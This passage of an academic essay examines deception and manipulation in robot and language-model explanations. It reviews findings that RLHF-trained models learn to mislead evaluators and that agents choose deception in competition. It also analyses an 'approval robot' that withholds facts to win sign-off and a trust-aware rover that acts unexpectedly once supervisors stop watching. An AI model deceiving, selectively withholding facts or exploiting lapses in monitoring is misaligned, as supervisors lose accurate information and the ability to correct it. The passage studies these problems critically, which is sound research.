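where G(s) is its real value and G_obs(s) is the value that people would expect from what they can see. (This E⁺ has nothing to do with the added statements above.) Training on their feedback maximises G_obs on average. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see depends only on what happened, without random noise, and the result of this training is worse than the best possible behaviour, then it must have at least one of two faults. The system may increase the overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may pay a real cost to avoid being underrated, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail, which they call overjustification.

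The problem would disappear if people knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Although their theorem is about actions rather than explanations of plans, the training goal resembles the persuasion process because in both, behaviour is judged by how it looks to the human.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes intended sophistry, which researchers deliberately reward, from unintended sophistry, which arises from standard training. In a programming task, models trained in the standard way learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Methods that detected intended sophistry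 did not reliably detect the unintended kind, so a test designed around programmed lies may miss those that arise from training.

Competition can have a similar effect. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents revised their own strategies without being told to deceive. The agents' reflections showed that Gemini had explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Guidance towards honesty worked well for Qwen but less well for a third model, Kimi, which still chose deception with a probability of 0.3. Unlike these agents, a robot explaining its route isn't normally trying to win. But *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, argues that the risk grows whenever reaching a goal depends on managing what people believe, and an explanation search has that kind of goal.

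Approval is also a poor substitute for truth as a training signal. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult exam questions, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 54% to 58%, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The explanations helped people somewhat, and the group that saw only answers had the highest share of misplaced trust. But a system rewarded for acceptance would have lost no reward by arguing for its wrong answers.

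An engineer who uses a trained system to explain an explicit planner can restore the truth constraint with a separate check. Before the robot speaks, a program looks up each edit in M_R and blocks it if it adds something that isn't there or denies something that is. This takes little computation and works however the system produced the explanation, as long as the program can match the explanation's sentences to entries in M_R. The check would have blocked both lies about the door, but not the explanation that the robot went to the pool to relax.

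## The line between explaining, persuading and manipulating

Checking every edit against M_R stops a robot from saying anything false, but it doesn't restrict which true statements the robot chooses. People can manipulate each other with true statements, as a salesperson can by praising a car's new tyres and not mentioning its failing gearbox. Whether a robot that selects its facts is also manipulating people depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

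### What makes influence manipulative

Papers on manipulation largely agree about persuasion and coercion. To persuade someone, in the narrow sense of rational persuasion, is to offer reasons the person can evaluate. To coerce someone is to leave them only one reasonable option. Both usually happen in the open. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation, and people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about language models, distinguishes persuasion from coercion in much the same way, but says only that manipulation is often covert.

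Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that people often notice when they are being manipulated. House buyers may know why the estate agent has been baking cookies, and customers may know that a company has deliberately made its subscription hard to cancel. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide an influence. That reply works better for the cookies than for the subscription, because a tiresome cancellation process wears down even people who know its purpose.

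Klenk also asks what has to be hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. The answer matters for a robot because a supervisor can see that the robot is defending its route, but not how it picked the facts it mentions.

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a dilemma for this view. Read strictly, it leaves out guilt trips and peer pressure, which people do think about, but broadening it to cover any non-rational influence would also include dressing up for a job interview. On the strict reading, model reconciliation could never be manipulative, because the explanation works only if the human reasons from it. But Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that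 someone can manipulate a person through their reasoning by controlling which facts that person has, in which case stopping to think doesn't protect them.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as leading someone astray. A manipulator tries to give the victim beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers less than ideal for the victim. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. Attention can also go astray, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This makes the account useful for explanations, since a robot can misdirect attention with true statements. The account covers nagging less easily, because nagging needn't produce any mistaken belief or inappropriate feeling. It also requires a manipulator with a view about what is ideal. Klenk describes a website owner whose software tests several designs and automatically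 installs the one that sells most. That design may be manipulative even though nobody meant to trick anyone.

Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to giving reasons. They want to produce an effect, and they don't choose their method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This definition works well for software, because engineers can read a program's objective and see what explains its choices. It may be too broad, though, since a job applicant who chooses a suit for its effect could also count as a manipulator.

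Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation covers every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that it is often more useful to identify what prompted the complaint of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. For robot explanations, the feature is the rule the robot uses to select facts.

### Two robots and one true sentence

Every explanation leaves something out, and even a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one of them first. If such choices were manipulation in themselves, nobody could explain anything honestly. So Breakey doesn't count it as manipulation when a speaker with little time presents only the points that seem most important.

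Even when some selection is unavoidable, not every way of selecting is acceptable, and the reason for the selection matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. One man uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. His push is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable.

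Suppose two search robots are in identical buildings, with the same M_R and M_H. Each plans to reach an injured person through the east corridor, and when its supervisor asks why it isn't using the north stairwell, each truthfully answers that debris is falling there. One, the accuracy robot, gives whichever true explanation will best help the supervisor predict its behaviour, while the other, the approval robot, gives whichever true explanation is most likely to get its plan approved. Here, the same answer is best for both purposes.

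The supervisors hear the same words, form the same belief and approve the same good plan. Neither robot bypasses anyone's reason or gives anyone a false belief. But on Klenk's account, only the approval robot is manipulative, because it didn't choose the sentence in order to reveal reasons.

That can make sense even when nobody is worse off, because the supervisors can draw different conclusions from what their robots leave out. If the accuracy robot says nothing more, its supervisor can infer that no other fact would have helped much in predicting the robot. The approval robot's supervisor can infer only that no other fact would have made approval more likely, because that robot would also leave out a fact that counted against its plan.

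On the next job, each robot has to tow a stretcher and can't climb stairs while towing it. Suppose the supervisor's model lacks only this fact and the fact about the debris, and that either one is enough to make the east corridor the best route. The figures below are invented.

| True explanation | Chance of approval | Next ten routes the supervisor predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Debris is falling in the north stairwell | 95% | 5 |
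| The robot can't climb stairs with a stretcher | 75% | 8 |
| Both facts | 85% | 10 |

Mentioning the stretcher fact lowers the chance of approval because the supervisor may then give the job to a human crew. The approval robot therefore mentions only the debris, while the accuracy robot mentions both facts. The approval robot's supervisor will wrongly expect it to take stretchers up the south stairs.

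The approval robot's choice meets the criteria of model reconciliation. Each fact alone is a complete explanation and requires only one edit. Each is also monotonic, because learning the other fact leaves the plan optimal. A search for the smallest complete or monotonic explanation could return either the debris or the stretcher, but never both.

The approval robot does what Breakey calls rational manipulation. The persuader argues for something they believe is true and justified, but deliberately withholds a true fact because the listener might take it as evidence against the conclusion. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The approval robot's plan is the best one in M_R, but the robot doesn't mention the stretcher because doing so would make approval less likely.

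We can call a robot's behaviour deliberate without settling questions about machine minds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) repeats a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. The approval robot meets this definition because it compares 95% with 85% before it speaks.

The search for a minimally complete explanation (MCE) resembles both robots. Like the approval robot, it stops as soon as the human should agree. But it leaves out facts because they are unnecessary, not because they would make the human doubt the plan, and it explains only plans that are optimal in M_R. In the Fetch example, the MCE includes the arm rule and omits the torso rule to keep the explanation short. If a robot omitted the torso rule because hearing it would make the user think the plan was missing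 a crouch, that would be rational manipulation, even though the user would hear the same sentence.

### Three tests

Since the sentence doesn't reveal the aim behind it, a designer needs other ways to tell acceptable selection from manipulation. Three tests follow from the arguments so far.

- **Disclosure:** would the explanation still work if the human knew the rule by which the robot selected it, and could the human accept that rule?
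- **Endorsement:** would the human still approve the plan after learning everything in M_R?
- **Survival:** would the approval last as further true facts came in, whichever came first?

Disclosure is close to what Breakey calls the "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only without the other person's understanding and consent. The accuracy robot could tell its supervisor, "I gave you the facts that would best help you predict me," and its explanation would work just as well. If the approval robot said, "I gave you the fact most likely to make you say yes," a sensible supervisor would ask what other facts it had left out.

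Survival is the monotonic property in everyday terms. Breakey similarly argues that it matters because a belief formed while evidence was suppressed may collapse when that evidence appears. Survival is stricter than endorsement, because the human can stop approving after learning some of the facts and approve again once they know everything.

The tests can disagree.

| Case | Disclosure | Endorsement | Survival |
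|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch gives only the arm rule, for brevity | passes | passes | fails |
| The approval robot mentions only the debris | fails | passes | passes |
| Jurors reach a verdict without hearing about past misconduct | passes | uncertain | may fail |

Fetch could openly say that it gives the shortest true explanation that is enough. A user who knew all of M_R would still find the plan optimal, but a user who learned only the torso rule next would reject it. With the approval robot, the plan remains optimal whatever else the supervisor learns, so the only fault is in what the robot selected to tell them. The two passes rely on the formal assumption that people approve optimal plans. On the invented figures, at least one supervisor in ten would change their mind if they heard about the stretcher, perhaps because they prefer human crews and M_R doesn't include that preference.

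The jury case is adapted from Breakey. Courts often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors. Jurors know that such rules exist and can expect this, so Breakey doesn't consider it rational manipulation. Yet a juror who later read about the defendant's past might regret an acquittal but still agree that the court was right to exclude the evidence.

Disclosure is the best guide to whether a robot is manipulating someone. The other two tests measure whether the plan deserved approval and how fragile the approval is. A designer who relied only on those two would conclude that the approval robot wasn't manipulating anyone whenever its plan was good.

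However, announcing a bad rule doesn't make it acceptable. Klenk warns that if concealment defines manipulation, people may rely on victims to detect it instead of regulating the manipulators. The supervisor could read a notice that the robot selects facts to win approval and still not know about the stretcher. The human has to be able to refuse the rule and get the missing facts.

### Deceiving people for a good cause

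The statements discussed so far are all true, but some researchers think robots should sometimes be free to make false ones. Kambhampati told ASU News, in *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, that white lies are "part of the societal lubricant" and that having a mental model of someone makes it possible to manipulate them. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue for deceptive robots in a 2017 book chapter, "White Lies on Silver Tongues". They argue, in Chakraborti and Kambhampati's summary, that deception for the greater good can be ethical, depending on the motive.

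Motive matters, as the two robots show, but a good motive doesn't make a lie safe. In one of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's rescue scenarios, a team member falsely reports that an area has already been searched. The teammate goes elsewhere, so the two divide up the building without a long negotiation over a poor connection. But if the one who lied breaks down or gets hurt before reaching that area, nobody will search it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that the case for such lies depends on how sure the machine can be of their consequences.

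Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, the manipulation is justified, but there is still a moral reason against it, so the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work. Breakey also allows exceptions in rare, high-stakes emergencies, but warns that people who want to manage others' beliefs tend to overrate their own judgement.

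A robot that lies to save bandwidth usually has an honest alternative. Instead of falsely reporting that a door is blocked, it could say, about as briefly, "I can't use that route. Details later." This message may be less convincing than the lie, but it lets the supervisor decide whether to trust the robot without the details.

#### Doctors, patients and consent

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare robots with doctors because medicine is perhaps the only field where people have seriously defended white lies as useful or even necessary. The *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text attributed to Hippocrates, tells doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because many patients have got worse after learning about their condition. In the nineteenth century, the American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's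 saddlebag.

A robot with better sensors or more computing power may also have more information than the person it works with. The paper acknowledges that its position on robot deception is as patronising as Holmes's. It reports that support for withholding bad news has fallen significantly among doctors and patients.

Consent is one reason to be wary of the practice. If a doctor hides part of the truth, it isn't clear what the patient is agreeing to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar*, a 2004 British case in which a surgeon was held liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. A supervisor who approves a robot's plan also gives a kind of consent. Even if the east corridor is the right choice, the approval robot has withheld a fact relevant to a decision the supervisor was entitled to make.

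Advance consent can change this. A commander might agree to let robots send only the shortest sufficient explanation during an emergency, or stage false alarms during training. The commander agrees to a general rule and doesn't need to know about each omission or false alarm beforehand.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that a lie is unethical if the speaker has invited the listener's trust. When a car dealer and a customer haggle, neither expects the other to be truthful about their final price. But if the customer asks about the airbags, the dealer's answer invites trust, so lying would be wrong. A robot's answer to a "why" question normally invites trust in the same way.

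Expectations also vary from place to place. The paper suggests that price negotiations involve more trust in Scandinavia than in the United States, so a bluff acceptable in one place may be a betrayal in another. A robot's designers therefore can't assume that users have consented to deception. Chakraborti and Kambhampati find it hard to say what an agreement to be deceived would look like, or what the legal outcome would be if things went wrong.

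The comparison with medicine has another weakness. A doctor's deception was traditionally meant to help patients recover and regain their independence, including from the doctor, but relationships between people and machines generally have no such end point. The argument for medical deception also relied on the patient's dependence, whereas a supervisor is supposed to be in charge of the robot.

A placebo is a deception that works partly because the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust is likely to wear away once people know that doctors routinely prescribe placebos. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm". Chakraborti and Kambhampati see it as a reason for machines not to lie for the greater good, because people will usually deal with the same machines over a long period.

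### Planning to earn trust

A robot can also take its supervisor's trust into account when it plans. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) divide trust into levels. The more the supervisor trusts the robot, the less often they watch it and the less readily they stop it. For each task, the robot can follow its own optimal plan without explaining it, use a perfectly explicable plan, or choose a compromise between the two. Perfectly explicable plans here include the optimal plan with enough explanation.

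A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, up to the maximum. After any other plan π, the probabilities are

trust rises: 1 − ω
trust stays the same: ω · P(π)
trust falls: ω · (1 − P(π)),

where ω is the probability that the supervisor is watching, and P(π) is the probability that a watching supervisor's trust survives the plan. P(π) is higher the closer the plan is to what the supervisor expects. At the maximum level, trust can't rise, so the first two probabilities are added together.

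In a demonstration with a simulated Mars rover, the probability that the supervisor watched the rover (ω) was 1 at the lowest of four trust levels, then 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24. The supervisor always lost trust on seeing the rover's lowest-cost plan (P(π) = 0). At the third level, this plan would raise trust 51% of the time, when the supervisor wasn't watching, and lower it the other 49%. At the top level, it would lower trust only 24% of the time. The best policy was to use explicable plans at the three lower levels and the lowest-cost plan at the top. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected long-run cost of about 179, compared with 416 for always using explicable plans.

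The robot thus behaves as people expect until they stop watching, and then does something they don't expect. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues consider complete trust an acceptable goal because they assume M_R is correct. If M_R might be wrong, they suggest a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves.

The disclosure test raises a further concern, even when M_R is correct. A supervisor might well accept the rule "I'll do what you expect until you know me, and then I'll do what is most efficient", much as people accept a probation period for a new employee, although watching a robot follow expected plans provides little evidence about its unexpected ones. In this model, trust rises even when the robot completes a surprising plan that nobody saw. The robot could earn trust more honestly by using the early tasks to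 explain the kinds of plan it intends to use later, which the model already allows.

The robot has no option to lie in this model. If engineers added false explanations and made trust fall whenever the supervisor discovered one, the planner would avoid the lies that the supervisor was likely to discover. But as trust grew, the supervisor would watch less and discover fewer lies, so the deterrent would be weakest when the supervisor relied on the robot most. Truthfulness therefore has to be a fixed constraint on what the robot says, rather than a penalty the planner can trade off against other goals.

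### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a ban on manipulative techniques that has applied since February 2025. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes an earlier version of the ban, which the European Parliament adopted in 2023 during negotiations. That version covered systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique had to have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also had to lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

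Under that wording, most slanted robot explanations would remain legal. The approval robot's supervisor would probably have approved the east corridor anyway, and the route harms nobody. Harm is also a hard standard to apply, because deciding which influences are harmful requires value judgements, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes. The case would be stronger if the supervisor, not knowing that the robot can't climb stairs with a stretcher, sent it to fetch a patient from upstairs and the patient died waiting. Even then, a court would have to decide whether telling someone only the most persuasive part of the truth is a purposefully manipulative technique.

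## What user studies have measured

Few experiments have tested whether selective or false explanations mislead people in practice. Most of the evidence on reconciliation explanations concerns whether people agree with a plan and trust the robot. Researchers have surveyed people on whether they would tolerate a robot's lies. The clearest experiments on false explanations have used news headlines and exam questions instead of robots.

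### Judging a plan after an explanation

The main evidence comes from two small studies that Chakraborti and colleagues ran after proposing model reconciliation. In the first, participants took the robot's role. Each saw 12 plans, each drawn on an accurate map next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the outdated map until the plan would look correct and optimal there. The 12 participants who got no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps, while the 10 who were told to be brief mostly gave explanations similar to the minimally complete explanation (MCE).

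The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but participants did not. The researchers suggest this was because the full lists were short and nobody was in a hurry.

Sarwar cites these studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The first study is weak evidence that it is natural, because the instructions told people to annotate a map. Their unprompted choices are more informative. Some compared the plan's cost with the cost of other routes, or argued against the routes they thought the teammate would prefer. Some left out map changes that a teammate could infer by watching the robot, such as a corridor being clear when the robot gets through it. More people agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a plan than agreed that they were sufficient.

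In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. On each map the robot proposed a route, and the player had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Players could pass without losing points or spend 5 points on an explanation, which appeared as changes on their map.

Most players who asked for an explanation then answered correctly. But after an MCE or a full list of differences, the correct answer was always "optimal", so a player who took any explanation as a sign of a good plan would have been right every time. Plan patches were a better test because on some maps they made the route look workable but not optimal. Players mostly noticed this, so they were evidently reading the maps. The robot's plan was still optimal in M_R on those maps, so players got credit for a false conclusion about the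 plan if it followed from the map they saw.

The game tested whether people can recognise a best route on an updated map. Players didn't have to remember anything about the robot or predict what it would do next. All the model differences concerned the building, so the result may not extend to rules about the robot itself, such as Fetch's need to tuck its arm before driving.

Players in the game also often departed from the theory's predictions about when people ask for explanations. When the robot's plan looked suboptimal on their own map, they failed to ask for an explanation about 40% of the time. When the plan was optimal on their map, they asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these unnecessary requests to the game's high stakes and the difficulty of finding an optimal route by eye.

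The points support this. A player who is right with probability p can expect 70p − 20 points without an explanation, and 45 points with one that removes all doubt. Asking is therefore worthwhile for anyone less than about 93% sure, even if the plan is optimal on their map. It is less clear why the other players didn't ask. The researchers saw no sign that people asked less as they came to trust the robot, and they suspect that many didn't notice a better route.

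*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) confirms that people are more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behaviour surprises them, although surprise only partly predicted whether they wanted one. A robot that explains itself only when asked will leave many misunderstandings uncorrected.

### Trust and satisfaction

After the game, most players agreed that the explanations had been helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. Nobody played without access to explanations, so something else may have caused the increase. The instructions described a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, but the robot never proposed one, and a dozen plans without a failure could be enough to make people trust a robot.

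Every explanation in the game was also true of the robot's model, M_R. Testing whether people's trust depended on this would have required a second robot that gave false explanations. The ratings also could not measure whether an explanation was faithful to the robot's choice, because a robot replaying stored routes would have produced the same screens.

Asking people whether an explanation reveals how a system reached its decision doesn't reliably show whether it does. Palod and colleagues asked this of participants in their exam-question study. Some had read the reasoning that the AI wrote before answering, and 56.5% of their responses called it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. Others had read arguments that a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. Those arguments played no part in producing the answer, but 83% of responses called them helpful.

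Newer work on robots hasn't closed this gap. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) discusses robots that reason about people's beliefs. People generally see such robots as more helpful and trustworthy, but the paper also cites evidence that a robot's explanations may not improve understanding or decisions. None of the studies it discusses under understanding and trust used criteria designed for evaluating explanations. No user study has yet tested the wheelchair robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. The paper suggests a study of whether people find the method helpful and trust the robot more, but this would not show whether they understood the robot.

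### Would people accept a lie?

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) surveyed 147 people online about misleading a teammate during a search of a damaged building. One group of 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. Participants rated how much they agreed that each action was fine on a five-point scale.

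One scenario involved a false report that an area had already been searched. Respondents split into two camps, for and against the false report. The split was much the same in all three groups and hardly changed when respondents learned that the teammate would probably find out.

White lies in explanations, such as blaming one blocked door instead of several piles of rubble, had more support. About 60% of the people who imagined lying to a robot approved. When respondents heard that a replay would probably expose the lie, approval no longer outweighed disapproval in the two groups where a human was lied to, but it still did in the group lying to a robot. Many people therefore seem to approve of lying to a human only if the lie stays hidden, which is what the disclosure test is meant to detect.

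In a third scenario, the participant or robot needs to get through a locked door and blocks a corridor so that the teammate has to unlock the door. People were ambivalent about doing this to a human and more positive about a robot doing it. About 60% approved of doing it to a robot. Support again fell if the teammate would find out. Across all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did.

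Respondents also considered the true summary that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. The survey stated that this information had played no part in the planning. Even so, more than half of the first group approved of giving it to a human teammate, and only 15% objected. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot was explaining and about 20 points higher when a robot was listening. This is good evidence that people accept reconstructions when they know the explanations are reconstructions. It is weaker evidence about unlabelled reconstructions, because a listener in the building wouldn't have known how the explainer had planned the route.

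The wording probably encouraged approval. Respondents had to say whether the lie was fine "since it achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively", so they answered on the premise that it would work. They also took the role of the deceiver or an onlooker, so none of them judged a lie that a robot had told them.

People's approval also depends on the kind of deception. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three stories. People generally approved of a robot that told a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her husband, who had died three years earlier, would be home soon. They didn't approve of a robot that complained it would be sore after carrying a couch, though they found it about as deceptive as the first robot. They approved least of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a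 rented house, and many held other people responsible as well as the robot.

The robot that secretly filmed resembles the one that hid its wish to relax by the swimming pool, because both concealed something about themselves. But Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, and people may have been reacting to the invasion of privacy rather than to the deception.

These surveys record opinions about imagined events, and someone who approves of a white lie in a survey may react differently to being told one. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi looked for experiments that measured how a robot's deliberate deception affected the people it deceived. Their searches, which ended in early 2024, found only 16. Deception damaged trust in some experiments and made people more engaged or improved their performance in others.

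A later experiment shows that deception can raise some ratings of a robot while lowering others. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot playfully tricked 91 people while handing something over, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. People enjoyed this more than an ordinary handover and rated the robot as more competent, but less reliable and less ethical. A single question about trust might not have revealed this difference. The trick was also easier to recognise than a well-chosen lie about a door would be.

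### How easily false explanations persuade

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how well people resist lies, which their stated tolerance for lies doesn't show. The 589 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system said whether the item was true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only this verdict, while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

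Wrong verdicts given without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for most of the change in belief.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of this difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one.

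When a deceptive explanation of a false headline didn't logically support its conclusion, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower than when it did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to deceptive explanations than others, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

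The result about logic is a problem for robot explanations because, in the persuasion process, the conclusion always follows from the edits, even when the edits are false. If a robot falsely says "there is no door there," a supervisor who checks its reasoning will find nothing wrong, because the only error is in the claim itself.

The experiment measured beliefs immediately after each explanation, so it doesn't show how long the effects last. It used GPT-3 output that the researchers had filtered for suitable examples, and it doesn't show how a more capable model would perform.

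Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested 205 participants with a newer model. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to defend them.

| Answers included in the average | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Those where people said they relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
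| Those where people said they relied on their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |

People relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and when they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. On the hardest questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The two most persuasive kinds of explanation both combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone.

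The near-equality in the first row applies only to answers where people credited the explanation. Across all questions, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Fan and colleagues never showed a wrong answer without an explanation, so they can't say how much of the misplaced trust the explanations caused. They also asked people how much they trusted each answer but didn't test whether people would act on it.

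Palod and colleagues did include a group that saw only the AI's answers, and they tested a possible remedy, which was to show people arguments both for and against each answer. People who saw these arguments accepted 47% of wrong answers and 68% of right ones, compared with 54% and 61% for people who saw no explanation. Summaries of the AI's reasoning had smaller effects in the same directions. The groups were small, so all of these differences could again be due to chance, but the remedy would be easy to try on a robot. The robot would have to report facts that count against its plan, which the approval robot avoids doing, as well as facts in its favour.

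### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people true, selective and false explanations of the same robot plans and then tested what they had learned about the robot. Existing planners make such an experiment possible, because a program can check every statement against M_R and compute what the robot will do next.

The robot towing a stretcher through the east corridor would be a suitable example. Participants would supervise a simulation of this robot over a series of jobs. They would all start with the same mistaken beliefs and see the same plans, but would be split into four groups.

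| Group | What the robot says about its route | Mistakes to expect later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | nothing | could guess wrong about the debris or the stairs |
| Full | debris is falling in the north stairwell, and it can't climb stairs with a stretcher | none |
| Selective | debris is falling in the north stairwell | expects it to take a stretcher up the south stairs |
| False | the door to the north stairwell is locked | the same, and expects it to avoid the north stairwell after a crew clears the debris |

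The full explanation is longer, which could affect how people respond, so the other two explanations could include true facts that participants already know. Half of the plans should be wasteful, so that a supervisor who approves everything does badly. The selective robot would choose true facts that make a wasteful plan look optimal, as the arm and torso rules did for Fetch's pointless crouch.

After several jobs, participants would no longer see explanations and would predict the robot's route in new situations. The instructions could follow those in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where participants guessed a language model's answer to a follow-up question with and without an explanation. They had to give the answer they expected from the model, even if they thought it was wrong. Robot supervisors would likewise predict the route the robot will take,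 not the one they would choose.

Researchers could score each group's predictions with Mayne and colleagues' formula for gain, using the group that received no explanation as the baseline. If that group predicts 40% of routes correctly and another group predicts 70%, the gain is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A group misled by false explanations might predict only 25% correctly, for a gain of −0.25. Researchers should report separate scores for situations that depend on a fact the robot mentioned, one it withheld and one it lied about.

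In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), people who had fully understood an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time. But 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time with little or no correct understanding of the objective. A good score alone wouldn't prove that someone had learned the robot's real constraints, so participants should also write down why they expect the robot to take each route.

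To measure detection, the researchers would ask participants after each explanation whether the robot's statements were true, and let them spend points on a camera image to check. The score would be the share of false statements rejected by the false group, minus the share of true statements rejected by the full and selective groups. If participants rejected 60% of the false statements and 20% of the true ones, the score would be 40 percentage points. If they rejected every statement, it would be zero. The selective group receives no false statements, so the researchers should also ask its members whether they think the robot has left out anything that matters to their decision.

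Some participants in the false group should learn about the lies halfway through and then keep supervising. Their later approvals and checks would show whether discovering a robot's lies reduces trust in it as much as the 2018 survey suggests.

The experiment would need far more people than the 27 who played the map game. If individual prediction scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points between two groups.

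All of this would test what people learn from statements about M_R. To test whether explanations are faithful to the robot's choice, some participants would also need to supervise a robot that replays stored routes but gives the same explanations as a robot that plans. The final task would put a fire on a stored route. Participants whose explanations mentioned only debris and stretchers would have good reason to predict a detour. Another group, whose robot had explained that it was repeating a stored route, should predict that it will drive into the fire.
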